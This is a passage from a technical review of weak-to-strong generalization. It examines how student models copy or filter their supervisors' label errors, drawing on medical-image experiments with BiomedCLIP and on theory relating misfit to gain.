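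These figures appear to come from the recordings used in training, so they mostly reflect how well the student fits its training labels. But its performance on new recordings also improved. With the least accurate transcripts, its word error rate there was 32.1% after finetuning and 14.1% after reinforcement learning. Unlike in weak-to-strong training, the teachers were also far better at the task than the student was at the start. Still, the same labels can lead to very different amounts of copying, so anyone measuring simulatability has to specify how the student learns as well as what it can represent.

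### More recent experiments with predictable errors

*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) added two human-like biases to judgments of which of two chatbot replies is better. In one experiment, it relabelled a fifth of 15,000 comparisons to favour the longer reply, which reversed 6.56% of all the labels. In another, it reversed 4.17% of labels in favour of the more sycophantic reply.

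Only about a third of the selected comparisons needed to change, so the longer reply had already won most of the others. A student that favoured long replies after this training might therefore have learned to do so from the original labels. To measure how much the injected errors added, researchers would need to train a student on the unaltered comparisons.

The errors are also less dominant than in Burns and colleagues' longest-prompt set. If the selected fifth was random, about four fifths of the comparisons that originally favoured the shorter reply still did. The errors follow a simple rule, but the original label is still the most common, so by the reasoning in the previous section, a student with enough data could learn the original preferences. The two biases have different error rates and come from different parts of the dataset, so comparing them wouldn't isolate the effect of error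 type.

*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) comes closer to an equal-rate comparison. Models trained on addition problems still performed well when up to 80% of the training data had random labels, but labels that a model had generated itself did more harm than random labels of similar accuracy. The model's mistakes usually began near the most significant digits, so they had a pattern that random errors lacked. However, because the same model was both supervisor and student, the experiment cannot separate the mistakes it copied from those it would have made anyway.

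Patterned errors aren't always worse than random ones: *From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026) reports the opposite on one of three medical image benchmarks.

### Predicting people's mistakes

Burns and colleagues expect future models to predict people's mistakes far better than their students predicted small models' mistakes. They meant the prompt experiment as an extreme version of that situation.

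Some evidence suggests that language models can learn to predict particular human mistakes. In *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, Ross and Andreas (2025) trained models to simulate the wrong answers of pupils with specific misconceptions, for use in teaching. Their method generates examples in which the misconception and the wrong answer are consistent, and training on these examples made the simulations more accurate. The models were deliberately trained on errors, so the result doesn't show that a model will give such wrong answers when it could also give the right ones.

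*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) studies a setting closer to ordinary training. It reports that language models finetuned on unreliable examples learn to imitate the errors in them and perform far worse than they do when finetuned on correct examples. The paper's proposed remedy, improving the examples, worked better than further training on preferences between answers, including in a test with more realistic human errors.

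Human errors may also correlate with features that models detect easily. Canavan and colleagues tested methods of judging whether political statements were factually correct, and nearly all the methods gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. If human labellers' politics affect their judgments of fact, a student might learn that pattern more easily than the truth.

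Burns and colleagues suggest using young schoolchildren as weak supervisors for strong models, to check whether the results are similar. Using questions with known answers, researchers could also train models of several sizes to predict which questions the children get wrong. If larger models predicted these mistakes better, the finding that larger students copy less might not hold for human supervisors.

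## Medical image models trained on structured and random errors

Burns and colleagues compared a real supervisor's errors with random ones but published the results only as graphs. *From Theory to Decision Rule* (Xu, James and Ryu, 2026) gives numbers for a similar comparison in which the supervisor labels medical images.

The supervisor is BiomedCLIP, a general model trained to match 15 million biomedical figures with their captions. It can label an image without further training by picking which of two descriptions, such as "malignant" and "benign", fits better. Xu and colleagues train one student on these labels. They train another on correct labels, after flipping enough of them at random to match BiomedCLIP's error rate. Both students also get the same number of correct labels, between 10 and 1,000.

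The supervisor, BiomedCLIP, has about 400 million parameters, while the main student has 8 million. The student is still better at the task once it has good labels.

Xu and colleagues score the students by AUC, the ranking measure that EleutherAI also used. A score below 0.5, the level of guessing, means the ranking is backwards. On tasks with several labels, the score is the average over the labels. They used three public benchmarks:

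- PatchCamelyon (PCAM) has small images of lymph node tissue, half of which contain breast cancer.
- ISIC 2019 has photographs of skin lesions in eight diagnostic categories. BiomedCLIP judges only whether a lesion is malignant or benign, and the researchers spread that answer across the eight categories.
- NIH ChestX-ray14 has chest X-rays with 15 yes-or-no labels, 14 for particular findings and one, "No Finding", for healthy patients. BiomedCLIP judges only whether an X-ray is abnormal, and the same answer becomes the label for all 15.

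| Benchmark, number of weak labels and error rate | Correct labels | AUC with correct labels only | AUC with BiomedCLIP's labels added | AUC with randomly flipped labels added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCAM (50,000, 27.2% wrong) | 10 | 0.579 | 0.844 | 0.946 |
| | 100 | 0.868 | 0.847 | 0.958 |
| | 1,000 | 0.936 | 0.854 | 0.958 |
| ISIC 2019 (5,000, 20.5% wrong) | 10 | 0.555 | 0.593 | 0.782 |
| | 100 | 0.656 | 0.605 | 0.798 |
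| | 1,000 | 0.854 | 0.738 | 0.813 |
| NIH ChestX-ray14 (5,000, 28.3% wrong) | 50 | 0.532 | 0.621 | 0.588 |
| | 100 | 0.539 | 0.619 | 0.575 |
| | 1,000 | 0.673 | 0.627 | 0.600 |

At every amount of correct labels tested, students trained on BiomedCLIP's labels had a lower AUC than students trained on labels with random errors, by 0.090 to 0.111 on PCAM and 0.075 to 0.195 on ISIC. On the chest X-rays, the students trained on BiomedCLIP's labels had the higher AUC, by 0.027 to 0.044.

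### Where BiomedCLIP's errors did more damage

PCAM is the cleanest of the three comparisons because the task has two answers and the error rate is the share of images that BiomedCLIP gets wrong. The student with random errors learned the task well even though more than a quarter of its labels were wrong. With 10 correct labels added, it scored higher than a student trained only on 1,000 correct labels. The student trained on BiomedCLIP's labels scored close to BiomedCLIP's own AUC of 0.84. A student trained on 5,000 correct labels reached 0.970. If that is the ceiling, PGR calculated from AUC is under 10% with BiomedCLIP's errors and about 80% with random ones.

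The number of wrong labels seems to matter less than which labels are wrong. When Xu and colleagues kept only the labels that BiomedCLIP was most confident about, the error rate fell from 27.2% to 16.4%, but AUC rose by only 0.01 to 0.03 for students with at least 50 correct labels. Making the errors random without removing any raised AUC by about 0.10. But the filter discarded about half of the images, which may have offset some of its benefit.

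Larger students were hardly better at avoiding the damage. With few correct labels, six networks of 8 to 89 million parameters all peaked between 0.841 and 0.865 on PCAM. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agree less with their supervisor, but their larger students may have already learned more about the task. Five of the six image networks were pretrained only on everyday photographs and the sixth was trained from scratch, so the larger ones had probably learned no more about tumours beforehand than the smaller ones.

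On ISIC, Xu and colleagues tried two training methods that discount labels the student's own predictions contradict. These methods raised AUC by 0.11 and 0.13 when the student had 1,000 correct labels to learn from, but with 100 or fewer they made little difference or slightly lowered it.

The gap is larger on ISIC than on PCAM but harder to interpret. The paper gives an error rate of 20.5%, but also reports that BiomedCLIP classified 64.7% of lesions correctly as malignant or benign, which would be an error rate of 35.3%. The lower figure may count errors over the eight categories separately, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. If the random labels contained fewer errors than BiomedCLIP's, part of the gap comes from the number of errors.

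The ISIC results also vary between experiments. Adding 5,000 BiomedCLIP labels to 100 correct ones lowers AUC by 0.051 in the main experiment but raises it by 0.053 in a test of different prompts. This difference of about 0.10 is smaller than the gap of about 0.19 between structured and random errors at the same label counts, so the direction of the gap is probably right even if its size is uncertain.

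Random errors also did some harm on ISIC. With 1,000 correct labels, adding the randomly flipped ones lowered AUC by 0.041, from 0.854 to 0.813. Adding BiomedCLIP's labels lowered it by 0.116. A little over a third of that loss could therefore come from the general harm of bad labels, and the rest might come from copying BiomedCLIP's mistakes.

### Why the result reversed on chest X-rays

Xu and colleagues attribute the reversal to how rare the findings are. Each finding appears in 0.2% to 17.7% of X-rays. Suppose one appears in 2%, or 100 of 5,000 images. If 28.3% of labels are flipped, about 72 of those images keep their "yes" label, but about 1,390 others are wrongly labeled "yes", so only 5% of the "yes" labels are right. BiomedCLIP's answer is crude, but an X-ray with any of these findings is more likely to look abnormal, so the answer still helps to rank X-rays for most findings.

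The results for individual findings support the claim about rarity. With 100 correct labels, the student trained on labels with random errors scored 0.534 on consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), while the student trained on BiomedCLIP's labels scored 0.752. On edema, they scored 0.592 and 0.799. The paper reports that random flips ruined the ranking for 14 of the 15 labels. The exception is presumably No Finding, which applies to more than half of the X-rays.

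With 100 correct labels, students trained on BiomedCLIP's labels scored about the same on ISIC (0.605) as on the chest X-rays (0.619), but students trained on labels with random errors scored much lower on the X-rays (0.575) than on ISIC (0.798). This suggests that the reversal happened because random errors were unusually harmful on the X-rays, not because BiomedCLIP's errors became harmless.

Xu and colleagues are less convincing when they argue that BiomedCLIP's answer carries more information about each finding than a randomly flipped label does. A label flipped 28.3% of the time is right 71.7% of the time whether or not the finding is present, so using it to rank X-rays would give an AUC of 0.717. The paper's AUC estimates for BiomedCLIP's labels average about 0.62 and exceed 0.717 for only three of the 15. For most findings, a single randomly flipped label was probably more informative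 than BiomedCLIP's.

A likelier reason is that BiomedCLIP's labels are easier to learn from a few thousand images. They all follow one pattern, abnormal or normal, while a student trained on labels with random errors has to find a separate, faint pattern for each finding. If so, the reversal should disappear with enough data, because random errors cancel out over more labels. In the paper's theory, too, the harm from independent errors vanishes as the number of labels grows. Every chest X-ray comparison between the two kinds of error used 5,000 weak labels, so the prediction remains untested.

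The error rates on this benchmark are not matched either. The 28.3% is the share of X-rays that BiomedCLIP wrongly called normal or abnormal, whereas the random flips applied to each of the 15 labels. For an X-ray with one finding, if BiomedCLIP correctly calls it abnormal, all 15 labels become "yes" and 14 of them are wrong, but if it wrongly calls the X-ray normal, only one label is wrong. BiomedCLIP's labels may therefore have contained more wrong entries than the random ones and still have trained a better student.

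### A label the student learned backwards

The paper's clearest sign of copying comes from the same benchmark. Because the researchers applied BiomedCLIP's answer to all 15 labels, every X-ray it classified as abnormal was also labeled "yes" for No Finding. A student trained on 50,000 of these labels and 50 correct ones scored 0.284 on No Finding, so it usually rated No Finding as more likely for an abnormal X-ray than for a healthy one.

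A general loss of accuracy would pull the score towards 0.5, not far below it. Reversing the student's ranking would give a score of 0.716, so it had learned to tell healthy X-rays from abnormal ones fairly well but was giving the opposite answer. The mistake came from how the researchers converted BiomedCLIP's output into labels, not from its analysis of the images, but the student was trained on these wrong labels in the same way as any others.

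However, with 50 correct labels, adding BiomedCLIP's labels lowered the student's AUC on No Finding by as little as 0.018. A student trained on the 50 correct labels alone must therefore also have scored well below 0.5, unless the smallest batch of weak labels did much less harm than the larger ones. The paper doesn't explain why the score would be so low. A student trained on thousands of correct labels would be a better baseline.

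Even so, this looks like a real case where comparison with random errors at the same rate hides copying, because BiomedCLIP's errors did less damage than random ones when averaged over the 15 labels.

### An earlier comparison on everyday images

Robinson, Jegelka and Sra (2020) had also got better results with patterned errors than with random ones, in *Strength from Weakness*. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. One set of weak labels came from a network they had trained to 90% accuracy. For the other, they kept each correct label with 90% probability and otherwise replaced it with a random class. The replacement could be the original class, so only about 9% of these labels were wrong.

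Robinson and colleagues measured how quickly the student's error fell as they added correct labels. If the error is proportional to 1/n^γ, where n is the number of correct labels, a larger γ means faster learning. They increased the number of weak labels in proportion to n².

| Weak labels | γ | Fall in error when the correct labels double |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.45 | 27% |
| From the 90%-accurate network | 0.97 | 49% |
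| With random errors | 0.81 | 43% |

These figures measure only how fast the error fell, so they don't show that the network's labels produced the more accurate student at any particular point.

The result probably differs mainly because of how Robinson and colleagues used the weak labels. They trained the part of the student that turns an image into features on the weak labels, then froze it. The part that turns features into answers learned only from correct labels. A consistent error may do little harm in this arrangement. If cats were always labeled as dogs and dogs as cats, the features would still separate the two animals, and a few correct labels would be enough to correct the names. Training on correct labels could likewise repair the backwards No Finding ranking just by reversing it.

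In the medical experiments, one network learned from both kinds of label together, with every label weighted equally. Even 1,000 correct labels made up only 2% of the training data on PCAM, so they could do little to offset BiomedCLIP's mistakes. On ISIC they made up 17%, which may be why the gap between the two kinds of error was smallest there. CIFAR-10 also had far fewer wrong labels.

### From extra damage to copied errors

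On PCAM, BiomedCLIP's labels did more damage than random flips at the same error rate, as expected if students copy its errors. But the extra damage could also arise because BiomedCLIP's errors probably fall on images that are hard for the student too. Random flips leave about 73% of the labels on hard images correct, whereas BiomedCLIP may leave far fewer. A student might then do little better than guess on those images, which would lower its AUC even if it hadn't learned BiomedCLIP's particular mistakes.

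Researchers could measure the overlap for the medical students by calculating BiomedCLIP's error rate separately for images that a student trained on correct labels got right and wrong. *SIMIT* does something similar for questions about images, splitting the labels' error rate by whether the model got the question right before training.

On PCAM, the students ended up near BiomedCLIP's own AUC, which also suggests that they copied its mistakes, but two models can have the same AUC and rank different images wrongly. Xu and colleagues further argue that a formula with a separate term for the labeller's systematic errors fits their results better than one without it. The fit is poor evidence because, on ISIC, it implies that one BiomedCLIP label is worth 1.46 or 3.84 correct labels, depending on the student, although the theory allows at most 1.

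The paper doesn't report how often any student agrees with BiomedCLIP, either overall or on the images BiomedCLIP gets wrong. It discusses "error correlation", but uses the term to mean BiomedCLIP's tendency to make the same mistake on similar images.

To get the missing data, researchers would run BiomedCLIP and both students on the same PCAM test images and save every answer. AUC is calculated without a cut-off between "yes" and "no", so they would have to choose one, for example by having each model answer "yes" on half of the images. Suppose the student trained on BiomedCLIP's labels is wrong on 24% of images and the student trained on labels with random errors is wrong on 12%. If the extra 12 percentage points were spread evenly, only about 3 would fall on the 27% of images that BiomedCLIP gets wrong. If nearly all 12 fell there, copying would be the most plausible explanation, provided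 a student trained on correct labels got most of those images right.

The prompt test on ISIC suggests a more direct way to measure copying. Xu and colleagues tried four wordings of the prompt, and one changed 88% of BiomedCLIP's labels from those produced by the original wording. Two students could use the same images, correct labels and network, and differ only in which wording produced their weak labels. If each student repeated the mistakes specific to its own wording more often than the other student did, neither hard images nor a general loss of accuracy could explain the difference.

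## Which errors are passed on, according to theory

Students copied some errors and corrected others in all of these experiments. Theorists can say exactly which errors a student will copy in the simplified case where its features are fixed and training minimises squared error.

### Splitting the supervisor's error in two

Suppose the task is to predict a number. The truth is f, and the supervisor's answer is g = f + e, where e is the error. Here, the size of a function means its mean squared value over all inputs, so the supervisor's mean squared error is the size of e. Like a linear probe, the student has a fixed list of features and can learn any weighted sum of them. With unlimited weak labels, training finds the weighted sum closest to g.

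Any function splits into a part inside the student's features, which is a weighted sum of them, and a part outside, whose average product with every feature is zero. The closest weighted sum to g is the part of g inside. So the student learns the inside part of f plus the inside part of e. The difference between this and f is the inside part of e minus the outside part of f. The average product of those two parts is zero, so their sizes add:

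student error = size of the part of f outside + size of the part of e inside

supervisor error = size of the part of e inside + size of the part of e outside

The student inherits the inside part of the supervisor's error in full and filters out the rest.

For example, let u, z and v be three independent coin tosses, each worth +1 or −1. The size of au + bz + cv is then a² + b² + c². The student has access to u and z but not v. If the truth is 2u and the supervisor's answer is 2u + z + 2v, the supervisor's error is z + 2v, which has size 5. The student learns 2u + z, so it copies all of the error in z but none of the error in v, and its own error has size 1.

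A student trained on ground truth would learn the inside part of f, so its error is the first term in the formula for student error. The second term is the error that the weak labels add. In this model, the difference between this student's predictions and those of a student trained on the weak labels is therefore exactly the inherited error, with none of the error that comes from the student's own limits.

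The model also fits the linear-probe experiment, where the student's features could express all of the supervisor's answers, including the mistakes. No set of features can express random errors that average zero on every kind of input, so these errors disappear with enough data.

The split is less clear-cut if a penalty or early stopping keeps the student from fitting its labels closely. *Accuracy Is Not Value* derives the general formula and includes an example where an inherited error helps. In it, the true value is 1, and the student learns to predict half the value of its label. With correct labels, the student predicts ½, for a squared error of ¼. If the supervisor wrongly answers 2, the student predicts 1, which is correct.

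### Misfit and gain

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) relates the student's gain to its misfit. Gain is the supervisor's error minus the student's. Misfit is the mean squared difference between the student's predictions and the weak labels. Both are 4 in the coin example. They are equal for any student that learns a weighted sum of its features and can express the truth, because both are then the size of the part of e that those features can't express.

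The theorem also covers students that learn other kinds of function, provided that any blend of two learnable functions is learnable too. Its proof is geometric. Let s be the function the student learned, and take a small step from s towards f. The result is still something the student could have learned, and s was already the closest such function to g, so the step can't bring it closer to g. The lines from s to f and from s to g must therefore form a right angle or a wider one. By Pythagoras' theorem, extended to wider angles:

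supervisor error ≥ student error + misfit

So the gain is at least the misfit. With weighted sums, the student could also move away from f, so the angle must be exactly 90 degrees and the gain equals the misfit.

Charikar and colleagues also proved a version for students that can't quite express the truth and are trained on a limited number of weak labels. Both limitations add error terms that shrink slowly. The terms for limited data fall with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving them takes 16 times as many labels.

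In experiments with artificial data, a small two-layer network supervised an eight-layer one, and the gain was almost exactly equal to the misfit across 100 tasks. On a real dataset about how readily molecules dissolve in fat, the published figures cover eight supervisors, and the gain was smaller than the misfit for all eight students. The difference was between 0.04 and 0.17, when the students' errors were between 1.07 and 1.24. This was presumably because the students couldn't fully express the truth or had too little data.

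*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the inequality to classification with cross-entropy loss. It measures misfit by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Neither kind of misfit measures how often the student and supervisor give the same answer. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.9, both answer "yes", but there is still misfit.

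### Disagreement as a good sign

Charikar and colleagues interpret misfit as the wrong knowledge that the student did not take from its supervisor. On this view, Burns and colleagues' finding that larger students agree less with their supervisors means that larger students reject more wrong knowledge. But misfit alone does not measure how much the student copied, because that also depends on the size of the supervisor's error. For example, if two supervisors have errors of 5 and 20, and their students each have a misfit of 4 and can express the truth, the students inherit errors of 1 and 16.

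If the student can't express the truth, disagreeing with its supervisor can even leave it less accurate than the supervisor. Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles in their artificial experiment, so that the better model supervised the worse one. The student then lost about as much accuracy as its misfit, where it had originally gained about that much. The same thing happened with the eight-layer network as the student when they cut its pretraining from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250. The larger network had learned worse features from so little data, so despite its size it was no longer the stronger model.

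They also suggest choosing among students trained by different supervisors by picking the one with the smallest difference between supervisor error and misfit. This picked the best student on the molecule data, but it requires correct labels to calculate the supervisor's true error.

### Two worlds that look the same

The earlier example from *Accuracy Is Not Value*, with two versions of the truth, shows why no amount of unlabelled data can replace those labels. The three coins are the same, and the student again sees only u and z. The supervisor answers 2u + z + v, so the student learns 2u + z. The truth is ½u + v in world A and the opposite, −½u − v, in world B.

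| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Misfit | 1 | 1 |
| Supervisor's error, written out | 1½u + z | 2½u + z + 2v |
| Size of the supervisor's error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Part the student inherits | 3.25 | 7.25 |
| Part the student filters out | 0 | 4 |
| Part of the truth the student can't express | 1 | 1 |
| Student's error | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Gain | −1 | 3 |

Without correct answers, a researcher would observe exactly the same things in both worlds, including the inputs, the supervisor's answers and the student's answers. The student and supervisor disagree only about v. In world A the supervisor was right about v and the student lost that knowledge, while in world B the supervisor was wrong about v and the student dropped the mistake. *Accuracy Is Not Value* proves that, in one of the two worlds, any method that uses no correct labels will be wrong at least half the time about whether training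 helps, so no such method can guarantee better results than a coin toss.

The table also shows that a researcher cannot tell from the gain alone how much error the student inherits, either in total or as a share of the supervisor's error. The student gains in world B, yet it inherits more than twice as much error there as in world A. The share it inherits is smaller in world B, at 64% compared with 100% in world A.

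### How many correct labels are enough

Expanding the squares in the definition of gain shows what is missing:

gain = size of g − size of s − 2 × average of f × (g − s)

Researchers can get the sizes of g and s, which are 6 and 5 in the example, from unlabelled data. Only the last average depends on the correct answers. It is 1 in world A and −1 in world B, so the gains are −1 and 3. To estimate this average, researchers multiply the correct answer by the disagreement on each labelled item and take the mean. If they knew that one of these two worlds was the real one, a single noise-free label would be enough to tell which, because the product is always positive in world A and always negative in world B.

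In general they need more labels. *Accuracy Is Not Value* proves that the number of labels needed to tell a gain from a loss grows with the variance of the label noise and with the inverse square of the gain, so a gain half as large takes four times as many labels to detect. Cutting the risk of a wrong verdict from 10% to 1% roughly doubles the number. For several supervisors judged at once, the number also depends on how much their disagreements with their students have in common. In simulations that allowed a 10% chance of any wrong verdict, between 100 and 110 labels were enough for up to 256 supervisors if all the disagreements were the same. If the disagreements were independent, the number rose from 175 labels for two supervisors to 749 for 256.

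Choosing how much weight to give each supervisor is a separate problem. With n correct labels and m supervisors, the expected loss from choosing imperfect weights is at most proportional to (m − 1)/n. This bound doesn't depend on how many features the student has, so a very large student doesn't by itself make good weights harder to choose.

These encouraging numbers help researchers decide whether to train a student and on whose labels, but they don't measure how much error the student copied. By the formula for student error, the inherited part is the student's error minus the error of a student trained on ground truth. Measuring it therefore requires enough correct labels to train that second student, or at least to estimate how well it would do.

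### Errors that cost too much to copy

Lang and colleagues explain filtering without assuming squared error or fixed features. Their supervisor, the rule that looks for "incredible" and "horrible" in film reviews, mislabels a positive review that mentions a horrible villain. But it would correctly label a paraphrase that used "incredible" in place of "horrible". A student that gives paraphrases the same answer can't copy the mistake without also getting the second version wrong, so copying makes it fit the weak labels worse.

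This protection requires that the student treat most paraphrases alike and that wrongly labelled items have enough correctly labelled neighbours. Lang and colleagues express the second condition as a number c. If the student is right on 80% of the correctly labelled reviews, then at least c × 80% of the wrongly labelled ones must have a paraphrase among those it gets right. They estimated c by generating paraphrases with language models.

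| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated c | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Supervisor's error rate | 11% | 33% |
| Highest student error rate the theory allows | 5% | 37% |
| Student's actual error rate | 4% | 35% |

On this one dataset, the theory correctly predicts that the student will correct its supervisor on negative reviews, but it does not guarantee this for positive ones. The theory requires the lowest c over all the functions the student could learn. Lang and colleagues searched for it by retraining on random samples, so the true value may be lower.

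They also describe a student for which the protection fails. A student that only counts words can put a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and none on any other word. It then matches the supervisor perfectly, errors included, because changing one word is enough to change its answer.

Lang and colleagues' guarantee weakens as the student disagrees more with the weak labels, which is the opposite of Charikar and colleagues' result. The two results are compatible because they cover different students. Charikar and colleagues' student fits the weak labels as closely as it can, so it disagrees only where it can't match them. Lang and colleagues' guarantee also covers students that disagree because they learned badly.

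### What happens as students get stronger

All these explanations rely on something the student can't do. Charikar and colleagues' student can't express part of the error, and Lang and colleagues' student can't treat similar items differently. A more capable student may be able to do both. If the student in the coin example could also see v, it would learn the supervisor's answer exactly, and both misfit and gain would be zero.

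A strong initial preference for the truth would only delay this. Suppose 30% of weak labels are wrong, and an idealised Bayesian student compares two explanations. One is that the labels are the truth with 30% random errors. The other is that they follow the supervisor's rule, which gives each observed label a probability of 99%. Each label multiplies the odds in favour of the supervisor's rule by about 1.8 on average. If the first explanation starts out a million times more likely, about 23 labels cancel that advantage. If the initial odds are 10¹⁰⁰ to one, it takes about 380.

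Real students go much longer than this before they copy the supervisor's errors, and one reason may be that the supervisor's exact rule isn't among those they can learn. A student larger than its supervisor may still be unable to simulate it, since imitating another system's particular mistakes can take far more capacity than doing the task. So copying may return only when the gap between the models is very wide, which is also when people would most want weak supervision to work.

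Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, object that earlier theories restrict the student by assumption, which makes it unclear whether the student is the stronger model. Their student has vastly more units than its teacher and is able to imitate it. As in Oliveira and Paquette's analysis, the student imitated the teacher when training ran to the end but did far better than the teacher when training stopped at the right time.

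The proposed explanation is that gradient descent learns the most prominent patterns in the data first. In the theoretical model, the truth consists of prominent patterns, while the teacher's errors are spread over fainter ones, so stopping training early leaves most of the errors unlearned. However, if the teacher is as good as its size allows, the student's error can't fall below roughly the square of the teacher's. For example, a teacher with an error of 0.1 can't produce a student with an error much below 0.01.

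### How limited data can prevent copying

A student may not need to stop training early. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026), the teacher and student have the same features and training method, and both are trained until they fit their labels perfectly. The student can still outperform the teacher if the number of weak labels is right. With fewer labels than features, many solutions fit perfectly, and the training method selects the one with the smallest weights, which can't fully reproduce the teacher. The student misses too much of the truth if there are too few labels, but it learns the teacher's noise if there are too many.

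The useful range can have gaps. Depending on the noise and on how quickly the patterns in the data fade in importance, adding labels can help, then hurt, then help again before finally hurting.

In Zeinalpour and Najafi's second model, the student has more features than the teacher. Whichever is scarcer, weak labels or student features, controls how much of the teacher's error the student inherits. If labels are scarcer, adding too many removes the benefit, but if features are scarcer, extra labels help because they only reduce the student's estimation error. Zeinalpour and Najafi point to the language models in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, whose advantage over their teachers also disappeared with enough teacher output. That result matches the upper end of their range but doesn't test the mechanism.

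The students in *What Makes a Strong Model?* train on each weak label only once, and they can filter out the teacher's random error because they learn some patterns faster than others.

Early stopping and limited data therefore filter out errors only if the errors are harder to learn than the truth. A student could learn a supervisor's simple bias, such as a preference for long answers, before it learns the finer points of the task.

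### From linear models to language models

Most of these proofs assume fixed features, but finetuning a language model changes its features. *What Makes a Strong Model?* gives two reasons for this simplification. Very wide neural networks behave during training much like linear models with fixed features, and Malladi and colleagues (2023) found that such a model approximately describes how language models change during finetuning. *Accuracy Is Not Value* limits its claims about finetuning to cases where such an approximation holds, and all its experiments use artificial data.

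Burns and colleagues' longest-prompt errors show how the approximation could fail. A linear student with one feature for the right answer and another for the prompt's length could not copy these errors, because no weighted sum of the two features reverses the answer only on long prompts. If fewer than half the prompts are long and length is unrelated to the answer, the student would give the right-answer feature a smaller weight but still correct every error. The finetuned language models instead learned these errors faster than they learned a real supervisor's errors. Either they already had a feature that combined answer and length, or finetuning created one.

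The theory also predicts average squared differences, whereas most of the experiments count right and wrong answers. A student can move closer to the truth on average and still get more yes-or-no questions wrong, if it improves on questions where the improvement doesn't change its answer.

Researchers could test how well the linear picture fits a finetuned model if they have both students' probabilities on the same test items. In the linear model, two calculations give the same inherited error:

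- the mean squared difference between the weakly trained student and the ground-truth-trained student
- the average of that difference multiplied by the supervisor's error

Both give 3.25 in world A and 7.25 in world B. For language models, chance differences between training runs would raise the mean squared difference, so researchers would first have to train each student several times to estimate that effect. If the two results still differed widely, the split into inherited and filtered error would poorly describe what the student had learned.
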